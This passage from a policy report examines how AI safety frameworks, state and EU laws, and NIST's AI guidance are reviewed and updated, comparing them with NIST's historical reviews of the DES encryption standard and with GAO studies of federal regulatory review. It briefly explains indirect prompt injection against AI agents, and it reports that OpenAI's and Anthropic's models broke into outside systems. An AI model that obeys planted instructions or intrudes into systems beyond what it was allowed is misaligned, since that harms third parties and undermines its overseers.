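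If the companies' reading of the law is right, the annual review requirement also applies to their compliance documents rather than their main policies, which they can change largely as they like. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the thresholds are still right. Anthropic published all five 2026 versions of the policy after SB 53 took effect, and for version 3.2 it described the changes without explaining why it made them. If the policy were its legal framework and those changes were material, Anthropic would have had to justify them. OpenAI's promise to review its Preparedness Framework every year is voluntary.

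SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything companies claim about their management of catastrophic risk in any document, including their main policies. A regulator could also argue that the main policies are themselves frameworks under the law. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits Anthropic's policy fairly well, whatever the company calls it. Anthropic could reply that it has written another document for this purpose and that the law doesn't require it to have two. The wording of SB 53 doesn't clearly settle the question.

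OpenAI has committed to keeping its compliance document up to date with its policies and procedures under the two laws, and the document's top cyber tier uses the wording of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI finishes the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August 2026, it will probably also have to update the compliance document and publish a justification. Readers could then compare its reasons with the changes in both documents.

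Google DeepMind, by contrast, put its review clause in its main framework. It added the clause two months after the Code came out, and the wording of the trigger closely follows the Code's, so the Code is a plausible source. In April 2026, the company replaced its yearly duty to update with a duty to review, which is all that the Code and SB 53 require. A legal minimum may have encouraged the company first to adopt a deadline and later to relax it.

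### The first annual deadlines

As of 5 December 2026, no company could have missed SB 53's annual deadline, because the law had been in effect for only eleven months. OpenAI counts the year from the date the law took effect, so its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. New York's review requirement begins that same day, and Illinois's begins a year later.

Some deadlines under the Code have probably passed, since its 12 months run from a model's release. OpenAI doesn't specify the Code's "Effective Date". If that date is 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began, OpenAI's first assessment was due less than two weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would have had plenty of new evidence to consider in an assessment at that time.

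It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other signatory has completed an assessment, or whether the AI Office has challenged one. The public may not learn that a review took place, because the state laws require publication only when a company makes a material change. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks and any updates, but that clause does not mention the assessments. If a company publishes nothing in January 2027, Californians won't be able to tell whether it reviewed its framework and found it sound or did not review it.

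### How the laws will be reviewed

Legislators in all three states also provided for reviews of the laws themselves. In California, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence each year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an online record of the reports that agencies owe, lists due dates up to 2039. As of August 2026, it showed no filed report.

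According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department considers only public comments that arrived through its form before 1 June 2026. If it publishes on the due date, the review lag for those comments will be seven months. With the same timetable every year:

average wait = 12/2 + 7 = 13 months

longest wait = 12 + 7 = 19 months

The department may use newer evidence it gathers itself, so these figures apply only to evidence the public submits. Even so, California will examine its computing threshold far sooner than the EU, which has no review of its equivalent scheduled until August 2029.

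The criteria for California's review favour keeping a definition based on computing power. The department must consider how easily companies can tell before training whether the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and how simple the definition is. Before training a model, a developer can plan how much computing power it will use but can't know what the model will be able to do. So even if the department finds that computing power has become a poor guide to danger, it might still have good reason to keep the threshold.

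The review also covers only which companies and models fall under the law, not what those companies must do, so the department has no duty to consider whether the annual review clause works. New York's and Illinois's reviews are broader. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's new AI office must publish a report each year from 2028 with "recommended updates to this article, if any". Illinois officials have a similar duty from 2029, and by then they should be able to draw on the first audits. Officials in either state could recommend that companies publish the results of reviews that change nothing, but in all three states the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

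The EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the two years run from the Code's publication in July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. The Commission expects the Code to need periodic updates, possibly because of new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the AI Act.

An updated Code won't automatically bind the companies that signed the old one. The AI Office will send them the new text and invite them to sign it, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. If the evidence supports much stricter duties, the companies that would have to meet them can decline to sign and try to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

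## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its report on attacks against AI

The EU's Code is backed by a law, but the AI documents of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, are not binding. NIST has not changed the text of its AI Risk Management Framework since January 2023, and the revision it is now preparing began with a White House instruction to delete three topics. By contrast, it publishes its report on attacks against AI systems in dated editions, and each new edition has covered attacks on AI agents in more depth than the last.

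### Why a voluntary framework matters

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and can't fine a company for ignoring its advice. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI and to update it periodically. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The framework is general enough to apply to a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's chatbot. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible and how much risk to accept), map (work out what a system is for and whom it might affect), measure (test the system) and manage (deal with the most important risks first and keep watching them).

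Other institutions give companies reasons to follow the framework. A customer can require a supplier to follow it by contract. An anonymous online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists Colorado and Texas among the states whose laws offer companies some legal protection for following it. According to the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), no financial regulator has made the framework a rule, but supervisors expect much the same of banks and insurers. Regulators might also use a newer NIST document to judge whether a company has been diligent, according to KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026).

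If a law or contract refers to the latest version of the framework, NIST can change what a company has to do by editing the text, and neither the legislature nor the customer has to agree. If the law or contract refers to version 1.0, the company may have to keep following advice that NIST has withdrawn.

### The promise of a review by 2028

In version 1.0, NIST called the framework "a living document" and promised to review its "content and usefulness" regularly to decide whether it needed an update. It expected a review with formal input from the AI community "no later than 2028".

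This is a weak commitment to review. NIST expects to meet the review date but doesn't have to, and it did not define "regularly" or promise to publish its findings. The clause also doesn't name any event, such as a serious incident, that would trigger an earlier review.

NIST also re-examines its encryption standards every five years. On that schedule, a finding about AI would wait 30 months on average, even with no review lag. In that time, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double about seven times on METR's trend since 2023.

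In the framework's executive summary, NIST promised to update the framework in response to three kinds of evidence: changes in technology, standards elsewhere in the world, and users' experience. None of these prompted the revision now under way.

### The instruction to delete three topics

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). NIST mentions this instruction in its online notice about the revision and repeats the promise of regular review, but leaves out the 2028 date.

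By 5 December 2026, 500 days after the instruction, NIST does not appear to have published even a draft, and its website still offers version 1.0. Deleting a few references shouldn't take 16 months, so NIST may be preparing a larger revision with technical changes, or it may have given the task a low priority.

A voluntary framework imposes no duties, so this section treats the practices it recommends as its commitments. On that basis, the effect of the White House's instruction depends on how literally NIST takes it. The executive summary mentions harm to the environment, "inequitable" outcomes and sustainability, but doesn't use any of the three terms on the White House's list. Rewording those passages wouldn't change the practices that the framework recommends.

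The clearest target for deletion is in the govern function, where NIST recommends that organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce when they manage AI risks, and that diverse teams inform their decisions. Deleting these recommendations would loosen the framework substantively.

A broader reading of the instruction would affect more of the text. In the measure function, NIST recommends assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and running AI models. NIST could keep this recommendation, since a company may want to know its electricity use for many reasons, or treat it as an indirect reference to climate change. Misinformation is more prominent in a 2024 supplement on generative AI, in which NIST covers large-scale misinformation campaigns as a threat to "information integrity". The White House did not specify whether the supplements count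 as part of the framework.

Neither reading affects the advice closest to the companies' frontier safety frameworks, such as advice on testing systems, securing them and responding to failures. Misinformation comes closest to being an exception, because it overlaps with harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind and the EU's Code both treat as a potentially severe risk.

### Values and measurable risks

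The White House cited free speech as its reason for the deletions. It wanted developers to build AI with freedom of expression in mind, and the AI that the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) adds that a related executive order called diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology that distorts facts and could make AI less reliable.

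A reasonable argument for this is that laws and contracts refer to the framework, so a contested political goal in its text can become almost a requirement without a vote. An elected government is also entitled to change what its agencies recommend. This argument is strongest for the recommendation on workforce diversity, which concerns how a company should staff its teams. Even there, NIST had argued on practical grounds that people with different backgrounds bring out assumptions that others overlook.

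The argument is much weaker for the other two topics. Researchers can test whether a model produces convincing falsehoods and measure how much electricity its training used. People may disagree about how to respond to the results, but they can hardly decide without them. The White House gave no example of the framework leading a company to build a biased or untruthful system.

Critics have concentrated on the consequences of the instruction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats it as part of a wider attempt to cut regulation in a country that already has little. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that those relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the deleted risks. A company with a good compliance team can do that easily, but a small one that uses the framework as its checklist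 probably won't notice what is missing.

Under the five-part test, this is an off-cycle revision for a political reason, with no new findings about AI's abilities or harms. However, it is not representative of everything the Action Plan asked of NIST. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a NIST briefing for its advisory committee, counts more than 25 actions that name the agency, including work on how to measure and evaluate AI models.

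One of the plan's requests led NIST to collect evidence about incidents. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and announced the resulting report 172 days later, on 2 November, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report identified a need for NIST to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to help model developers prepare for them. Between the workshop and the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, which is the kind of incident the participants had met to discuss.

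### Supplements to an unchanged text

NIST has responded to new kinds of AI by publishing supplements without changing the core text. The first was the generative AI profile of 26 July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. This one covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false answers, help with chemical or biological weapons, and leaks of personal data. For each risk, NIST suggests actions under the four functions.

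The profile came out exactly 18 months after version 1.0, which is fast for a standards body. NIST wrote it because an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023 required it within 270 days, not because of NIST's own review clause. NIST published it on the last day allowed. President Trump has since rescinded the order. The best-known addition to the framework and the planned deletions therefore both began at the White House, although the addition responded to a real change in the technology.

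More supplements have followed, and several of them are still drafts or plans:

| Supplement | Latest step | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile | Published July 2024 | Twelve risks and suggested actions |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025, then working sessions in spring 2026 | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence, resisting attacks that use AI |
| Control overlays | In development | Existing security controls, adapted to AI systems |
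| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | Risk management for operators of essential services |
| Documentation templates | First public draft, July 2026 | What developers tell the public about their AI |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's separate cybersecurity framework instead of the AI one. NIST intends organisations to use both frameworks and the profile together. The overlays are more specific than the profile. Each one selects security controls, such as rules on who may access a system, from NIST's long catalogue and adjusts them to suit a certain kind of technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the overlays should complement the profile and support the use of the AI framework. NIST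 wrote the documentation templates as a "zero draft", an early text meant to speed up the work of formal standards bodies.

Supplements have advantages as a way of keeping up with evidence. The four functions don't become obsolete when a new model comes out, because an organisation has to test a system and assign responsibility for it whatever the system can do. The lists of particular dangers and defences do age, but NIST can replace them without reopening everything else. Version 1.0 took a formal request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts. Repeating that for every advance in AI would be slow, and it would let lobbyists and politicians argue about the whole text each time. A stable core also helps the companies that have built their procedures on it and the legislators who refer to it.

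The main drawback is that a supplement can add advice but can't easily withdraw any. Suppose companies that faithfully followed the measure function kept missing the same type of failure. A profile for hospitals could warn hospitals, but everyone else would still be following the faulty advice. Correcting it for everyone would require revising the core, and the only scheduled review that would look for such faults is due by 2028.

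A company that wants NIST's current view on AI agents may have to read two frameworks, two profiles and a set of overlays, some of them unfinished. A law that refers only to the framework may not cover the newer documents. NIST also has to keep each supplement up to date, so the same staff have more texts to review.

So far, the supplements seem better for responding to evidence of new dangers. They covered generative AI within 18 months, while the core text is nearly four years old and still general. But they are a poor substitute for finding out whether the core text works. NIST's own research is also a reason for more frequent updates. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). The proof is about those systems' defences, not guidance documents, but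 guidance on the defences will have to change as they do.

### Dated editions of the report on attacks

NIST's other document covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. An attacker might alter a stop sign so that a car misreads it, tamper with training data, or extract private information from a trained model. The report, which is voluntary like the framework, defines and classifies such attacks and describes defences and their limits.

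NIST published the first edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) on 4 January 2024, though it is labelled 2023. The second edition followed on 24 March 2025. NIST released a draft of the third on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December.

| | January 2024 | March 2025 | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the previous edition | – | 445 | 595 |
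| Attacks on agents | No section | A section of less than a page | The main focus |
| Index of attacks | None | One, with a number for each type | Two, one of them for attacks on agents |
| Word for the technology | AI | AI | SI |

Agents make indirect prompt injection, an older type of attack, more dangerous. The attacker places instructions in material that the AI system will read, and the system may treat them as if they came from its user. A chatbot that follows them may give a wrong answer, but an agent may send a file or change a setting.

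The first edition already had a long section on indirect prompt injection, but none on agents. The second edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) added a section on agents, which shared a single page with another new section on benchmarks for measuring vulnerability. NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on attacks against agents and on how to reduce the damage. If METR's trend since 2023 held, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubled four or five times between the second edition and the draft, so the report's emphasis changed as agents became more capable.

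The second edition also added sections on real-world evasion and poisoning attacks and on how to evaluate defences. It dropped the first edition's sections on one kind of software flaw in the AI supply chain and on the choice between open and closed models.

Indirect prompt injection was in both of the first two editions of NIST's report on attacks against AI. The first edition also had a subsection on "abuse violations", which the second turned into a broader category called misuse, partly by renaming it and partly by organizing the material better. Adversa AI's *NIST's New AML Taxonomy*, a security company's comparison of the two editions, therefore overstates the difference when it lists misuse and indirect prompt injection among the additions. The second edition's short section on agents was a more important addition.

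NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update its report on attacks against AI every year, in effect an informal duty to revise. The draft update came 230 days after the report's first anniversary, and the final version will be later still, but NIST had a good deal to add. The due date doesn't explain the draft's timing, though the expectation of regular editions may have kept a team working on it.

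NIST describes the basis for all three editions of the report in nearly the same words, crediting a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, so its stated reasons are of little help in judging the revisions. The report's citations are more informative, because readers can check whether the research behind each type of attack is newer than the previous edition.

NIST's report on attacks is also easier to keep up to date than a company's safety framework. When researchers find a new attack, NIST can add it to the classification without requiring anyone to delay a product or pay for better security, so companies that would resist a stricter threshold have no reason to object. Political parties have little reason to object either, because none has a position on how to classify data poisoning.

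NIST, unlike xAI, records even small corrections. Vassilev and colleagues replaced the second edition's file eight days after release. According to the report's web page, they did so because some authors' employers had changed names or owners and the descriptions of figures for blind readers needed improvement. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on a page of the index.

### From "AI" to "SI"

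The 2026 draft replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", throughout its official summary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had polled his social media followers, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

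The order renames AI without changing what the term covers. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that SI includes everything federal law already defines as AI, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents stay as they are unless amended. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The switch in NIST's draft is cosmetic, though a new definition could be a substantive change if Congress adopted it.

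One revision can therefore contain both a substantive change and a cosmetic one, and the cosmetic one may be easier to see. The abstract of the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording of the 2025 edition almost exactly, apart from "SI" and the name of the publication series. The keywords are also the same, and still include "artificial intelligence" but not agents. Someone who compared only the abstracts would conclude that NIST had changed only a name.

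The new name causes problems, even though it does not change any advice. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. Under the order, a program that predicts which borrowers will default also counts as "super intelligence". Wiley warns of further consequences if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. NIST wrote the report to give people a common language for attacks and defences, and a term that only the US government uses undermines that purpose.

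NIST has also applied the new name to older work. Its page on the *Cyber SI Profile* uses the new title for working sessions held in April and May 2026, months before the order. NIST also changed the title of its general page on AI to *Super intelligence*, but that page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. If NIST renames the framework when it publishes the revision, state laws and contracts that cite the framework will use its old title.

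## The DES encryption standard and its five-year reviews

NIST hasn't yet held the review it promised for its AI framework, but it completed several reviews of an older standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES was a US government standard for encrypting unclassified data from 1977 to 2005, and for most of that time NIST had to review it every five years. In 1983, 1988 and 1993, NIST left the encryption method unchanged, although researchers had been publishing estimates of the cost of breaking it since 1977. NIST restricted DES in 1999, after a nonprofit had built a machine that broke it in 56 hours.

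### Why DES had a limited life

DES makes data unreadable with a secret key, and the same key makes it readable again. The method is public, so a message stays secret only as long as nobody else has its key. IBM designed DES, the National Security Agency modified it, and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, issued it on 15 January 1977. Banks came to rely on it.

A DES key contains 56 ones and zeros, which allows 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, different keys. An attacker who has some text in both readable and encrypted form can encrypt the readable version with one key after another until the result matches. This always works eventually, and on average it takes half the keys:

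average search time = 2^56 ÷ (2 × keys tried per second)

According to *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976), the bureau's test equipment would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. But the keys can be divided among machines, so about six million copies of that equipment would have finished in a day. The security of DES therefore depended on the price of computing. Whenever that price halved, the cost of a search also halved, and only a longer key could make up for it.

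Meissner's report covers a workshop of experts that the bureau held in August 1976, before it adopted DES. The experts estimated that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and that nobody could have one running before 1990. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that he and Martin Hellman, both cryptographers at Stanford, published a lower estimate in June 1977 of $20 million for a search lasting a day.

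The two groups roughly agreed on the machine's price and disagreed mainly about when it could be built. NIST's *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004) states that the government had expected DES to last 15 years, until 1992. The bureau's own experts, who gave the later date, had therefore allowed for a working machine two years before the standard was due to retire.

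### From paper designs to a working machine

Later estimates varied a good deal. Diffie describes a 1981 paper in which Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1985 a machine costing half a million dollars could find a key every hour. His prediction was too optimistic, so the bureau had some reason to distrust such forecasts in the 1980s.

It had less reason to distrust Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, who presented a detailed design for a key-search machine in 1993. Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, relied on mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. The machine would cost $1 million and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Between the 1977 and 1993 designs, the price of a search halved every two to three years, falling by a factor of roughly 70 to 140 in total, depending on whether the "day" in the earlier estimate was a maximum or an average.

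Actual searches for DES keys came later. In 1997 the security company RSA offered a prize for breaking a message encrypted with DES, and volunteers won it by sharing the work among computers across the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, then built a machine with custom chips to disprove US officials' claim that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to break one message. EFF's *Cracking DES* also describes a joint search with volunteers in January 1999.

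| Date | Design or search | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | About a day |
| 1981 | Jueneman's forecast for 1985 | $500,000 | An hour |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1997 | Volunteers' computers | Shared computer time | Five months |
| Early 1998 | Volunteers' computers | Shared computer time | 39 days |
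| July 1998 | EFF's machine | Under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | The machine plus shared computer time | 22 hours 15 minutes |

EFF was lucky to find the key in only 56 hours. Its machine tried 88 billion keys a second and had covered about a quarter of the possible keys by then, whereas an average search would have taken 4.7 days. Wiener's design should have averaged 14 hours for the same money, although his price left out the cost of designing the machine, which Clayton, a Cambridge security researcher, puts at about half a million dollars. A careful reader of Wiener therefore learned nothing new from EFF about the cost of a search, but officials could no longer call the threat theoretical.

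### What NIST decided at each review

The standard's official name was FIPS 46, for Federal Information Processing Standard, and NIST added a number with each new edition.

| Date | Decision | Scheduled | Reason given | Evidence cited on key search | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Reaffirmed | Yes, more than a year late | None in NIST's later summaries | None in those summaries | Unchanged |
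| January 1988 | Reaffirmed as FIPS 46-1 | Yes | Protection would outlast the equipment | None | Unchanged |
| December 1993 | Reaffirmed as FIPS 46-2 | Yes, 11 months late | Protection would outlast the equipment | None in the standard | Loosened |
| October 1999 | Restricted to older systems in FIPS 46-3 | Yes, 10 months late | Searches increasingly feasible | A recent attack with custom hardware | Tightened |
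| May 2005 | Withdrawn | Yes, by NIST's account | No longer secure enough | Vulnerability to massive parallel computing | Tightened |

The National Bureau of Standards said its 1988 revision, *Data Encryption Standard*, contained "only editorial and other nonsubstantive changes", such as new addresses and references. The bureau also judged that finding a key by trying every possibility was "extremely unlikely in typical threat environments".

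NIST repeated that judgment word for word in its *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993), about four months after Wiener presented his design. The revision made a substantive change unrelated to key search, allowing agencies to run DES in software without a waiver and to use other approved algorithms instead.

Part of the explanation may be the calendar. In NIST's *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1992), the agency asked for comments by 10 December 1992, well before Wiener's presentation, and it published its decision 385 days after that deadline. With a review every 60 months and a lag of 12.6 months:

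average wait = 60/2 + 12.6 = 42.6 months

longest wait = 60 + 12.6 = 72.6 months

NIST could also use newer material. According to its *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2*, NIST wrote a detailed justification that the public could inspect in a Commerce Department reading room in Washington. NIST may have addressed Wiener's design in that justification, but agencies that relied on the standard itself would have found the same reassurance as five years earlier.

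The standard also had a trigger clause, under which NIST would re-evaluate DES if it learned of a technological breakthrough or a mathematical weakness. Cheaper chips met neither condition, because they lowered the price of a search only a little each year and Wiener had deliberately avoided new technology in his design. Scheduled reviews are supposed to catch this kind of gradual change, but three consecutive reviews failed to do so.

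### Triple DES, AES and the old equipment

NIST changed course in *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999), stating that it could no longer support DES for many applications after "a recent hardware based DES key exhaustion attack". It made Triple DES the preferred method and limited ordinary DES to systems that already used it. Triple DES encrypts each block of data three times with two or three different keys, giving an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. Even at 112 bits, trying every key takes 72 quadrillion times as much work as it does for ordinary DES.

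This was a scheduled, substantive tightening based on new evidence, so on the five facts it counts in favor of the review clause. But the tightening probably didn't depend on that clause. EFF produced the evidence, and the trigger clause would arguably have obliged NIST to respond whenever it appeared. NIST had also told agencies in 1997, between reviews, that they could use Triple DES if they needed more security. The review did come at a convenient time. According to NIST (1999), it was due in December 1998, five months after EFF's result, and NIST had released a draft for comment by mid-January.

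The review clause more plausibly contributed to the permanent replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In the 1993 edition, NIST promised to consider stronger alternatives at the 1998 review and said it might propose one as a replacement. It asked cryptographers for candidates in September 1997, according to *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 197, Advanced Encryption Standard* (2001). This was three months after the volunteers' first success and ten months before EFF's result. An agency needs more than three months to prepare an international competition, so NIST must have begun before either result. It received 15 candidates, narrowed them to five, and published the winner as a standard in November 2001.

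Installed equipment then kept DES in use. NIST let agencies keep running their existing DES systems after 1999. For new equipment that had to work with those systems, it advised them to buy Triple DES products, which could also run ordinary DES. When NIST proposed withdrawing DES in 2004, 15 organisations and individuals responded. Seven were in favour, and five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised problems such as the transition (Federal Register, 2005). Under NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005), agencies could keep using approved DES products until 19 May 2007, almost nine years after EFF's machine found its first key. Diffie had predicted something like this in 1998, when he wrote that no proof of insecurity would outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment.

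### Was reaffirming DES a mistake?

The best case for reaffirming DES is that no replacement was ready. In 1992 DES was NIST's only approved method for protecting unclassified computer data. Withdrawing it might have left agencies with incompatible products of unknown quality, or with no encryption at all. DES was probably still good enough for most federal data in 1993, because breaking it would have cost $1 million, more than most attackers could spend.

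This justifies keeping DES but not waiting so long to supplement it. NIST had listed repeated use of DES as an option when it opened the 1993 review, and Wiener recommended triple encryption. NIST explained in *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) that in 1993 it had thought the key was long enough for the standard's expected life and had counted on Triple DES to add security when needed. It could have reaffirmed DES and told agencies with valuable or long-lived secrets to start using Triple DES immediately.

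NIST was also partly responsible for the lack of a replacement. AES took a little over four years from the call for candidates to the finished standard. If NIST had begun a similar competition after the 1988 review, it could plausibly have had a successor by 1993. A reviewer who finds nothing to replace a weakening rule should start work on a replacement, or the next reviewer will face the same problem.

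EFF gave a less charitable explanation, accusing the government of pressing industry to use DES and even weaker encryption while hiding how easy DES was to break. The government did restrict exports of stronger products, so it had a motive to play down the weakness of DES. But NIST also ran an open competition for a much stronger cipher, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep encryption weak, at least by 1997.

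The risk to DES was easier to calculate than most AI risks are. Everyone knew how many keys there were, and anyone could work out the price of a search from the speed and cost of chips. No one knows how much ability an AI model needs before it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a test designed today may miss the danger entirely. Uncertainty is therefore more excusable in reviewers of AI rules than it was at NIST. There is also less reason to expect that reviewing AI rules every few years will be enough, since such reviews worked poorly even for DES, where people could calculate the danger 20 years ahead.

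### How NIST reviews its cryptography now

In the 1999 edition, NIST replaced the five-year deadline for DES with reviews "as appropriate". A Crypto Publication Review Board now aims to examine each of NIST's cryptographic publications at least every five years, or sooner if problems arise, according to NIST's *Background and Approach*. The board asks for public comments, NIST reviews the publication internally, and the board publishes a proposed decision with a summary of the analysis. After a second round of comments, NIST announces the final decision.

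NIST's *Completed Reviews* lists 23 decisions since 2021, and NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* adds one from 19 November 2026. The definitions come from NIST's *Publication Decision Options*.

| Decision | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reaffirm | No changes | 1 |
| Update | Corrections and clarifications, no technical changes | 3 |
| Revise | Significant changes, possibly technical | 13 |
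| Convert | Withdrawal, with some content moved elsewhere | 1 |
| Withdraw | Withdrawal | 6 |

NIST kept the technical content of four publications and decided to revise, convert or withdraw the other 20. This looks very different from the early DES reviews, but the board was working through a backlog. Of the 23 publications on the main list, only one was less than five years old when its review began, and the median age was about eleven and a half years. One that NIST withdrew in 2021 dated from January 1998. Many of these documents would have needed changes under any procedure, so the high rate of change is weak evidence of how a five-year cycle would perform if reviews happened on time.

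A decision to revise a standard also does not change it immediately. In March 2023 NIST decided to remove SHA-1, an old method for computing digital fingerprints of data, from one of its standards, but it acknowledged in *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard* that work on the new text had not yet begun.

The board explains better than most AI companies do why it leaves something unchanged. When NIST reaffirms a publication, it prints the date on the title page, so readers can tell that someone has checked it. The board's first review, in 2021, was of AES, which had been adopted almost 20 years earlier. Mouha (2021) went through the published attacks in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. With a 128-bit key, the fastest attack listed on the full cipher takes about 2^126 steps, not much better than trying all 2^128 keys. NIST (2023) then issued an update with better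 diagrams, clearer definitions and no technical changes.

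## Mandatory reviews in older US regulation

Most mandatory reviews across the US government have ended without a change, although NIST has changed most of the cryptography publications it has reviewed since 2021. Voluntary reviews led to action more often, partly because agencies tend to choose rules they already expect to change. The Clean Air Act's five-year reviews of air quality standards have a better record than most mandatory reviews. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) last tightened its limit on fine particles off schedule, after a change of president, relying partly on science it had assembled for a scheduled review.

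### What agencies did after 1,300 reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied nine agencies for its 2007 report *Reexamining Regulations*. The agencies regulate fields such as health, safety, the environment and finance. They issued almost 60% of final federal rules from 2001 to 2006 and reported completing more than 1,300 reviews in that period. GAO collected answers to a standard set of questions, interviewed officials and outsiders, and examined a small sample of reviews in detail. It called a review mandatory if a law, executive order or similar directive required it, and discretionary if the agency acted on its own initiative.

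The most common result of a mandatory review was no change. Officials reported that discretionary reviews led to action more often, but GAO couldn't measure how often, because agencies hadn't documented many of them. Some agencies typically wrote up a review only if it changed a rule, which makes discretionary reviews look more productive than they are.

GAO also sorted by cause the changes to existing rules that agencies listed in the government's December 2006 regulatory agenda. EPA officials had named seven laws that required them to hold reviews, but 63 of EPA's 64 changes were at the agency's own discretion. Across the agencies, typical causes were new technology, petitions and informal feedback.

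The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was an exception. A law requires bank regulators to check every ten years for outdated or unduly burdensome rules. The corporation credited this review with at least four changes to its own rules, and the regulators together sent Congress more than 180 proposals, which led to a law reducing burdens in nine areas. Banks had an interest in the result, which may explain why this review achieved much more than the others.

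Even when agencies reviewed their rules, they often collected little evidence of whether the rules worked. GAO found that they more often examined how well they had implemented a rule than whether it had achieved its goal. It identified only two reviews that focused on checking the original cost and benefit estimates. Many agencies also lacked figures from before a rule took effect, so they had nothing to compare later results with.

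Money and staff time were the other main obstacles. Officials at various agencies said they cut reviews first when budgets fell short. The Mine Safety and Health Administration held fewer reviews in 2006 because it was busy writing rules required by a law Congress passed after mining accidents that year. Incidents can therefore displace scheduled reviews as well as cause changes outside them.

### The selection effect and section 610

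Most discretionary reviews happen when someone has already found a problem with a rule. Suppose an agency has 100 rules and 20 need changing. Its staff notice 16 of the faulty rules, review them and change them all. Mandatory reviews later cover all 100 rules and find the remaining four faults. Only 4% of the mandatory reviews led to changes, compared with all of the discretionary ones, but without them the last four faults would have stayed. A better measure of a review clause is therefore the number of faults it uncovers that the agency would otherwise have missed or ignored.

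A later GAO study, also titled *Reexamining Regulations*, fits this explanation. Almost all the completed analyses of existing rules it covered led to changed regulations or other action, which is unsurprising when agencies plan their own analyses.

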